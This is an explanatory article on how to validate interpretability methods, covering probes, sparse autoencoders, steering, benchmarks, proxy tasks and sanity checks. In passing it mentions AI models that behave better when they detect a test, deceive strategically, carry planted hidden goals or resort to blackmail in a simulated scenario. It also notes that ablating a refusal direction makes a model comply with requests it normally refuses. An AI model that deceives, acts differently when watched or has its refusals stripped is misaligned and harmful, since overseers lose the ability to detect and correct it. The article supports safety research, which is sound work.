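# How to validate interpretability methods: benchmark concepts or applications with real stakes

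## What interpretability methods are and what it means to validate one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. An interpretability method is a procedure that turns a model's inputs, internals or outputs into a statement about how the model works, for example that a loan model's rejections depend heavily on postcode, or that a chatbot's internal state differs when it is about to refuse a request. Validating a method means using evidence from outside the method to check whether its statements are correct and useful. An evaluator can do this with simple concepts for which she already knows the answer, or with real problems where somebody will act on the result.

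Such methods are needed because of how people build modern AI. A neural network has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the outputs come close to what the developers want. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that developers design this training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Those mechanisms can be odd. One small network learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, and the network's correct answers alone could not have shown it, because any other correct method would have given the same answers.

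### The main kinds of method

When a model processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. White-box methods read or change these activations, while black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. An engineer might use one to find out whether a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays relies on the lungs or on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film.

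A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether some piece of information is present in them. In the common linear form, the probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are fitted to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a probability. A company could run a probe on a deployed chatbot to flag replies during which the activations resemble those recorded when the model was lying.

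Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require someone to name the concept first. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, sometimes millions, and it outputs a list of those active features. Researchers can use it to search for things they did not anticipate, such as a feature that becomes active only after a new round of training.

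Steering adds or subtracts a direction v in activation space while the model runs, so that an activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The output is a change in behaviour. A common way to compute v is to take the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. A developer might use steering to make a model refuse less often, and a researcher might use it to test whether a direction found by a probe affects behaviour.

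Circuit analysis gives a diagram of the components and connections that together produce one behaviour. Researchers build the diagram by replacing a component's activations with those from a different input and measuring how much the output changes. An engineer could use a good diagram to trace a wrong answer to the step in the computation that caused it.

Other tools turn activations into text. The logit lens, an early and simple example, applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which words the model would predict if computation stopped there. Newer tools use a language model trained to answer questions about an activation in full sentences, so an auditor could ask in plain English what goal the model being studied is pursuing.

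*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses throughout that these outputs support claims of very different strength. An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the model may never use it. Successful steering shows that a direction influences behaviour, but not how the behaviour normally comes about. The boldest claims, about mechanism, come from circuit analysis, but according to Barez and colleagues a typical circuit accounts for only 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. Validating a finding therefore has to start with writing down exactly what it claims.

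### Why a finding is hard to check

One can test an ordinary image classifier by running it on labelled photographs and counting the mistakes, but explanations come without labels. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the method was supposed to supply.

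Researchers have often evaluated interpretability methods by looking at a few examples and judging whether the explanations seemed sensible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that evaluation at the time rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this, since an explanation that makes no sense to anybody has failed a first test. But it doesn't let researchers compare two methods or tell when a method will work on a new problem.

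A convincing picture can also be false, which is a more dangerous failure. Some saliency methods produce maps that are insensitive to the model's parameters, and different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

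They illustrate the problem with a classifier that labels a photograph "bird" and two candidate heatmaps, one sensible and one strange. The strange map could mean that the model is sound and the explanation method has failed, or equally that the method works and has exposed a flawed model. The sensible map is hardly better evidence, since it could come from a sound model faithfully explained or from a flawed model whose faulty explanation happens to look right. Someone who looks only at the heatmap cannot tell these cases apart, and so may abandon a model that works or trust one that does not.

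Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as the third step of reverse engineering. Researchers first break the network into parts, then form hypotheses about what each part does, then test those hypotheses. On this view, even a detailed explanation is still a guess until it has been tested. If the test fails, researchers go back and either divide the network differently or revise their hypotheses about the parts.

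### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps someone do a task better than they would without it.

An example shows how plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness differ. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose such a model labels a photograph "fish", and one method produces a heatmap that highlights the fish while another produces one that highlights the fingers. The first heatmap is plausible but wrong. The second is faithful, though most people who saw it would suspect a bug. It would be very useful to a marine biologist who wants to run the model on underwater footage, where there are no hands, because she could tell from it that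 the model will probably fail. It would make no difference to an angling club that uses the model to sort its members' trophy pictures, because those always include a hand.

An intervention can also be useful when the explanation of why it works is unfaithful. For example, adding a steering direction can improve a model's behavior, but it may act through a pathway that the researchers never identified. Whether the mistaken explanation matters depends on how far future conditions drift from the test conditions.

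Barez and colleagues offer a simple measure of usefulness. Ask people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, once with the explanation and once without it, and take the difference:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people correctly predict the fish model's answers 60% of the time unaided and 85% of the time with the heatmap, the heatmap's utility is 0.25. Subtracting the unaided rate matters because 85% would be unimpressive if people managed 84% with no explanation. The same formula works for repairing a model, with "error fixed" in place of "correct prediction".

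### Three levels of evaluation

The most common way of sorting these tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who divide them by who takes part and how real the task is. They note that many systems, such as a machine that sorts post by postal code, need no explanation because their mistakes have small consequences or because people trust them after long use. People want explanations when they cannot write down everything they require of a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a bank that wants a "fair" loan model may be unable to define fairness completely. An explanation lets a person look for problems that the written specification does not cover.

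Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher computes a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this fits best once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task. Lay volunteers can take part, so participants are more numerous and cheaper to recruit than specialists. They might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a harder version, the volunteers also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

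Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with it and the researcher measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the tool's help with that of an explanation written by another human, which is a demanding standard. They also accept a shorter or partial version of the task when experts have little time.

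Their rule for choosing, taken from ordinary machine learning, is that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution". A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors needs to test it with doctors, while one who offers a general-purpose method needs to use a range of standard tests. They also wanted results at each level to inform work at the others, and imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to learn which simpler tests predict success on which real tasks. Filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

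According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, researchers in that field rarely ran application-grounded evaluations because they take a long time and each is specific to one application. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

Tests on benchmark concepts mostly fall at the functionally-grounded end of this scale, where a program does the scoring, and tests on real problems fall towards the application-grounded end. The match is only rough, because the stakes of a test don't depend on how many people take part in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim define the application-grounded level by experiments with people, but a probe that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot is a real safety use that can succeed or fail without anyone looking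 at an explanation. And a study with human volunteers can use a toy concept that has no practical importance.

### A city's country and a release decision

A benchmark concept is one a researcher chooses because the right answer is known or easy to label. In a real-stakes application, someone will act on the result, and an error has practical or policy consequences.

One way to validate an interpretability method is to test it on a concept whose correct answers are known, such as the country a city is in. Suppose the method identifies one part of a language model's activations as the place where the model stores this fact. A researcher can run the model on a question about Paris and replace only that part of the activations with the values from a question about Tokyo. If the model now places Paris in Japan, and its answers to unrelated questions about Paris do not change, the method has located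 the concept. RAVEL, one of several public benchmarks that Barez and colleagues describe, tests methods with swaps of this general kind. Success shows that the method can locate this kind of concept in this model when someone specifies the concept in advance, and other laboratories can repeat the result. The test does not show whether the method would find a concept that nobody had named.

Now suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model, and its auditors use the same method to look for signs that the model deceives its users. They have no known answers to check the method's results against. The method succeeds if it helps them reach a better decision than they would have reached from the model's outputs alone. If they find a real problem, confirm it by other means and have the developer fix it before release, that is good evidence that the method was worth using for this team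 and this question, which is close to what an official who relies on such audits wants to know. It is weaker evidence about the method itself, because skilled auditors might have found the problem by reading transcripts, or the method might have pointed them to the right place for a wrong reason. If the auditors find nothing, they can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the method failed to detect a problem.

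## Choosing what to test on: benchmark concepts or real applications

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much a test like the one on a city's country is worth. Some want findings proved on tasks that people outside the field would care about. Others defend tests with known answers, or curiosity-driven research with no application in view. They mostly disagree about a few separate premises, and one can accept some of these while rejecting others.

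### The case for applications

The researcher Samuel Marks has made the basic argument for testing on applications, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, acknowledges that its own proposal is very close to his. Marks worries that an interpretability finding may be illusory, or that it may be true but unimportant. His example of the first is a saliency method that was insensitive to a model's parameters and produced pictures as convincing for a network with random weights as for a trained one. To illustrate the second, he imagines someone discovering that, through a numerical quirk, a small language model stores the phrase "tough luck" as a vector 1.00001 times longer than it should be, a fact nobody could use.

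Researchers do have checks for illusions, such as repeating the analysis on a random network. But they invented many of these checks after an illusion had already fooled people, so new kinds of claim tend to arrive before the tests that could expose them. Marks therefore proposes a more general check, which is to use the finding for a downstream task, meaning a task whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies. "Find the circuit for this behaviour" does not, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

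1. A finding can look right and be false, or be true and not matter, and existing checks will miss some of these cases.
2. A false finding should break down when someone tries to do something with it, and a trivial one should not help.
3. So a finding that lets researchers solve a problem nobody else can solve is less likely to be false or trivial.

To show that a new method does something nobody else can do, researchers have to compare it with baselines, the simpler methods it has to beat. For example, someone who uses a model's internals to make it more honest should also try telling it to be honest, putting examples of honest answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on those examples.

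Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration. In a fair fight, the researcher fixes what everyone may use, such as the model's internals and a particular dataset, and has to beat the best method that works within those limits. A no-holds-barred contest removes the limits, so a rival may collect better data. In an application in the wild, the researcher works on a problem that arose in practice. Marks helped develop SHIFT, a technique for stopping a classifier from using gender as a clue to profession. SHIFT was a fair-fight demonstration, and he expects that it would lose a no-holds-barred contest.

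He asks researchers only for fair fights. He thinks these provide most of the benefit for validation, and that the harder grades also raise the question of whether people will actually encounter the problem. His position is closer to that of the defenders of benchmark concepts than the word "application" suggests, because a fair fight can use a toy problem with a known answer and nothing at stake.

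### Success without understanding

The second premise is open to doubt, because an intervention can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, if researchers use a steering vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and the model then behaves worse, the vector itself may have caused the bad behaviour, rather than the reduced awareness.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this into an objection to the whole programme. It describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether a chosen measure has improved. The essay predicts that a field that tries to keep both will end up keeping only the second, because "the metric moved" is easier to show. Interpretability researchers would then do the extra work of studying internals and still have their methods judged against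 ones that skip it. One of the essay's examples is a tool that puts activations into words. Its developers warn that the text could describe structure that the activations do not contain.

The essay includes no data on which lines of research have survived, so its forecast about incentives is a guess. But it seems right that a better score does not establish a mechanism.

Google DeepMind's team answers that a task can itself test understanding. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who do not know the goal to find it. They can also look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively, or write inputs by hand that should fool the model if their explanation is correct. In one case, researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply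 with requests it would normally refuse. When they removed it, the model complied.

The team adds that the result should not be stated purely in interpretability terms. It would be weak evidence to report that an SAE feature affects the model and seems, from the examples that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Better evidence would be that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail in a simulated scenario. This answers part of the objection, since a correct prediction rules out explanations that predicted something else. But several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour.

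*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes choosing tasks that nobody could do well without learning about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of altering its activations. It suggests training an AI assistant on many examples of such a task and making the assistant's knowledge readable. In one such system, an encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model using only that list. Choosing tasks this way makes it harder to score well by a shortcut, but it doesn't establish how much of the assistant's knowledge reaches a person.

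### Proxy tasks for systems that do not exist yet

The DeepMind team wants to help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) turn out well, but it cannot test methods on a system that has not been built. So it starts with an account of how its work could help and picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.

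Suppose researchers want to be able to check whether future models are safe. A sensible North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested. The proxy task could be to take a current model that behaves better when it notices a test and try to suppress that effect. To judge the proxy, the researchers ask whether success on it would change their minds about progress towards the North Star. If it would not, they need a different proxy.

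In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explains that both parts are necessary because an objective task helps to show that an insight is true, while the link to a North Star gives some reason to think it useful. The team differs from Marks here. It thinks downstream tasks are good at producing true insights, but that a researcher could solve an otherwise unsolved problem without doing anything important. The team changed its mind about SAEs after it began testing them on proxy tasks.

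The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's team raises this objection itself, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal might diverge, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it stops tracking the goal.

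Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports the team's approach but points out that the team never fully explains how anyone would know that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. This gap is serious because detecting drift properly would take an independent measurement of the goal, and researchers use a proxy because they don't have one. Keeping some tests out of development should catch crude overfitting, but not a flaw that all the available proxies share.

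One partial remedy is to use a task only as a final check. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic used steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not very helpful during the research. His team wanted to measure how often the model misbehaved when it no longer suspected it was being tested. If they had tuned their steering vector to raise that rate, the rate would no longer have been informative, so they needed to tune the vector only to suppress the suspicion.

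People also disagree about which proxies resemble the future. Researchers can study a problem that arose naturally in a current model, or they can build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known, usually undesirable, behaviour. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that model organisms will often be the better guide, because future systems will differ from current ones in ways that researchers can partly imitate. For example, forcing a model to begin its answer with "My secret is" and letting it continue may work today because models have not been trained to recognise the trick. A researcher could train a model to recognise it and test whether the trick still works.

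Nanda's team will use a model organism to test one narrow prediction. It is much less willing to explore one freely in the hope of learning something general, because an investigator can easily spend months on quirks of the artificial training. The team prefers to study a real model when one shows the behaviour of interest. Which side is right depends on whether the artificial training distorts the results more than the gap between current and future models does, and nobody can yet measure how much that gap distorts them.

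### Actionability and its barriers

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a broader case, covering performance as well as safety, that the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for success. They call work actionable if its insights inform decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and those decisions are aimed at a goal outside interpretability.

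They grade work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Some work scores low on both and still proves valuable. A 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as key-value memories recommended no particular action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing facts inside models. A study that scores high on both extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to human players.

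Orgad and colleagues blame three kinds of barrier for the shortage of work like the chess study:

- Incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering.
- Methods. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, and compare their results only with other interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.
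- Deployment. A user needs specialist knowledge and software, and usually direct access to a model's weights, which companies often withhold for their most powerful models.

The barriers reinforce each other, since methods that nobody deploys produce little feedback for improving them. To address this, the paper recommends that researchers name who will act on a finding and choose problems where knowing why a model behaves as it does gives an advantage. The problems it suggests include faults that persist as models grow, such as hallucination, and repairs that would otherwise require expensive retraining. The choice of test should then depend on the action, similar to Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule. For example, if the action changes a model's output, researchers should compare the method with prompting or fine-tuning and check that unrelated abilities stay intact.

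The definition is hard to satisfy. To show that people would not have made a decision without the method, an evaluator needs a second team that works without it, or at least a record of what the first team intended before it saw the results. Otherwise, the claim that "the finding informed our decision" is almost impossible to disprove.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give some idea of how rarely researchers go that far. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. By its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact, but only 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough, because the model recorded what the papers claimed and agreed with the researchers on 88% of just 25 answers that they checked by hand. Also, not every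 application needs a user study. The 76% includes papers that only discuss an impact, so it is a poor guide to how many methods would pass Orgad and colleagues' tests.

### Can interpretability win these contests?

The case for testing on real applications assumes that interpretability can contribute to them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reviews the reasons people give for doubting that it can.

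Potts disagrees with people who think large networks are too complex to explain. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, Potts argues, and networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that a faithful explanation will be short enough for a person to use.

Some engineers say the field needs results and can do without theory. Potts compares this to structural engineers deciding that they don't need models of wind shear. He also cites cases where interpretability led to better models, in response to critics who say it has improved nothing. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its input, led to improvements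 in a rival type of architecture.

He also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, and says it has played a part in all major innovations. The breadth of that claim makes it easier to defend, but also means it offers little support for any particular method, such as SAEs.

A related doubt comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple systems given more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts argues that insights from interpretability don't have to lead to systems built around human knowledge. For example, researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found schemes that scaled better, and these helped make very long inputs possible.

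Potts largely concedes the point on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals helped. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 supplied a candidate shortly afterwards. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

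Anyone who judges interpretability methods by how well they work in applications has to accept this kind of result. On some problems, methods that never look inside the model will do better, and an evaluation that leaves those problems out is not a valid test of interpretability.

### The objection from basic science

Requiring an application may also prevent research whose use nobody can foresee. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes this case with the history of glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were producing spectacles, which had a clear practical use. In 1609, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for an improved telescope, pointed it at the sky for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to ask what thinking is, since it gives people a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

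A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more sharply that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that requiring work to prove useful within ten years might have discouraged them from trying. Potts adds examples of fields that people once thought irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often obscure research turns out to be useful.

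Google DeepMind's team accepts that breakthroughs may come disproportionately from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. The team thinks researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies because they enjoy it. Its compromise is to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective task that would confirm the findings. It allows more time for inherently slow work, such as designing new architectures. Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau, because they want the field to track actionability but do not demand it of every paper.

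Bau's argument is about which questions researchers should pursue. It has less force against testing the answers, as his own story about Galileo shows. Before Galileo turned his telescope to the sky, he demonstrated it from a bell tower in Venice on ships up to fifty miles away, hours before anyone could see them unaided. The senators could confirm that the telescope worked by waiting for the ships to come in, but nobody could make a similar check on the objects he later saw in the sky.

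### The case for benchmark concepts

The main advantage of testing an interpretability method on benchmark concepts is that the right answer is known. For example, if researchers claim to have found the component that compares items in a list-sorting model, they can alter it to swap two chosen items and check that only those two change places. The usual objection is that such a clean result may not transfer. Orgad and colleagues value simplified setups as controlled testbeds but doubt that findings from them always hold in realistic use, and Potts would like to see more work on problems that really matter and less on toy problems.

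Benchmarks are also easy to run and repeat, so different laboratories can compare scores and see whether methods are improving. Mainstream machine learning developed this way, with researchers moving from small sets of handwritten digits to large collections of photographs as their methods improved. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, thinks the attempt to understand networks completely already has this kind of feedback. One measure is how much a model's performance drops when researchers replace some of its activations with values predicted from their explanation. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he and others can devise, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

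But a score can be repeatable without meaning much. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize measures that are mathematically precise but meaningless in practice, because nobody has checked whether better scores go with better performance on real tasks. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 35.3% used quantitative measures. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like these tools. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to validate such measures through experiments with people, separately for each task.

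Benchmarks can show why a method failed, an advantage often overlooked in a debate that is mostly about success. Suppose a method is supposed to locate where a model stores a city's country, but swapping the activations there doesn't change the model's answer. The model may lack this information, which a direct question would reveal. The method may have picked the wrong place, in which case swapping a larger part of the activations should change the answer. Or the model may store the fact in two places, so that swapping both changes the answer but swapping only one does not. Each of these problems needs a different fix. Auditors who find no deception in a new model have no comparable way to determine why.

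Gao also challenges the assumption that work on small models won't transfer to larger ones. A fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning, like a program that someone got running by changing settings at random. If researchers know why a safety technique works, they can better predict which changes will break it. He hopes that fully understanding GPT-1, OpenAI's small 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to understand its larger successor, and so on for each larger model.

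A sceptical commenter on Gao's post doubted that this step-by-step approach would get very far. Large models contain more detail than any person could hold in mind, and they sometimes compensate when a researcher disables one part, which hides what that part was doing. The commenter could not see how the ambitious programme would still differ from the pragmatic one if researchers settled for partial but more robust answers. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

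The table below compares the four kinds of test, which overlap. For example, the search for a planted goal uses a model organism as a proxy task.

| Kind of test | Ground truth | Realism | Cost | What a pass licenses one to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark concept | Known for every item | Low, because researchers choose concepts that are easy to label | Low; a program can do the scoring | The method can find or change this kind of concept in this model when someone specifies it in advance |
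| Model organism | Known for the planted behaviour, though the training may have had other effects | Medium; the model may be realistic, but the behaviour has an artificial origin | Medium; someone has to train the model and often recruit investigators who do not know the answer | The method can uncover a behaviour that researchers planted in this way |
| Proxy task | Clear for the measured outcome, often unclear for its cause | Medium to high, depending on whether the problem arose naturally | Medium to high, including the work of giving simpler methods a fair chance | The method helps with this task on current models; whether it will help with the final goal is a matter of judgement |
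| Live application | Usually missing at the time; later events or independent evidence may supply it | High for the case at hand | High, and hard to repeat | The method helped these people with this decision, provided that they would have done worse without it |

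## Checking that a finding is correct

"The model represents X" can mean several things, and a test that refutes one of them may leave the others standing.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that translates English into Spanish. Given "The doctor lost a stethoscope", the model writes "El doctor", the masculine form, although the English doesn't specify the doctor's gender. Suppose a researcher studies the model's activations and reports that the model represents the doctor's gender. She could be making any of the four claims below, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

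| Claim | What it means here | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone could read the doctor's assumed gender from the activations | No reasonable probe beats guessing on new sentences |
| The model uses it | The gender information affects the choice between "el" and "la" | Changing the information leaves the choice the same, even after the researcher has ruled out a backup route |
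| It explains most of the behaviour | The mechanism that the researcher describes produces most of the model's choices | With everything outside that mechanism disabled, the model mostly chooses differently |
| It predicts new behaviour | The explanation gives the right answer for unfamiliar sentences, such as ones about female doctors or male nurses | Predictions written down in advance turn out wrong |

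Researchers often test the first claim and then write as though they had established the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about statistical mistakes in the field, lists this among the main ways findings go wrong. The fourth claim is slightly different from the others, because a person who has watched a model for months may predict its behavior well without knowing anything about its internals. A correct prediction supports an explanation only if the prediction follows from that explanation.

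Lee and colleagues think interpretability could become a form of model evaluation in its own right, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up across runs and kinds of data, and predictive if it specifies what should happen in conditions nobody has tried yet.

To show how a claim can fall short, they imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model writes "el". The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the researcher can't tell which from sentences like those in the training data. If it stands for "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession, a bias someone may want to remove, whereas a neuron for "male" may only express a gender that the model got from elsewhere in the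 sentence. Testing a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two readings.

Lee and colleagues rate four common families of method against three standards, and none meets all three. Attention heatmaps, which show the words a model draws on most, fail every standard. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while SAEs fail on reproducibility. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, so they shouldn't carry much weight as measurements, but the complaint behind them is more useful. Researchers who intervene on a feature often find that several behaviours change at once, or that the intervention works on some inputs but not on similar ones. Unless they wrote down beforehand what should change and what should stay the same, they can count almost any outcome as a success.

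### Running the method on a randomised model

One easy check is to run the whole method again on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if the method gives much the same explanation for both networks, the explanation cannot depend on what the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this check on several popular kinds of heatmap. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmap each time. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only memorise these labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the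 same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

| Method | How it scores part of an image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a tiny change to a pixel would change the model's output | Passed |
| GradCAM | By the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives broad regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | By the gradient, after setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
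| Guided GradCAM | By multiplying the GradCAM and guided backpropagation scores | Failed |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | By multiplying a gradient, or an average of several, by the pixel's value | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained model. People find such maps convincing because they expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

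The mixed results have a similar cause. Gradient × input computes x · ∂S/∂x for each pixel, where x is the pixel's value and S is the model's output. Even if the gradient is noise, the shape of the image shows through because x is part of the product. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. When they ignored the sign of each score, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation still agreed to some extent. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that could not be seen from the pictures alone.

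Later work partly supports these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that those that leave the gradient unmodified as it passes back through the network all respond to randomisation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test result depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a faithful map and a meaningless one may both outline it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, guided backpropagation passed, as did the ordinary gradient, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps looked different for a random network.

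A failed randomisation test is strong evidence against using a method on the kind of image tested, but weaker evidence that the method is worthless everywhere. An evaluator should therefore run the test on images like the ones she cares about. Passing shows only that the method's map depends on the model in some way, which could be true even of a badly wrong map.

### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

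Researchers commonly judge an SAE by whether its features make sense. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so they automate the job. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "measurements and quantities". Then a language model uses the description to predict which passages or words activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

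In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. For the larger models, SAEs trained on the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real model. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance.

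The control suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of underlying features, nearly all zero at any moment, and D is the matrix that packs them into fewer dimensions. A random, untrained layer W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which still depends on the same sparse list z that an SAE could find. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

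Features in the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe and score, so an SAE can get a high interpretability score even when it has found nothing the model learned to compute.

Other measures distinguish trained models from random ones better. In a comparison on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, *SAEBench* (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the real model clearly beat those trained on a random one on most supervised tests, especially one that checks whether single features match known concepts. Some of that gap comes from the models' activations rather than the SAEs, since an ordinary probe on the raw activations scored 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The random model's SAEs scored higher on one test,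 which measures how selectively one can disable a concept.

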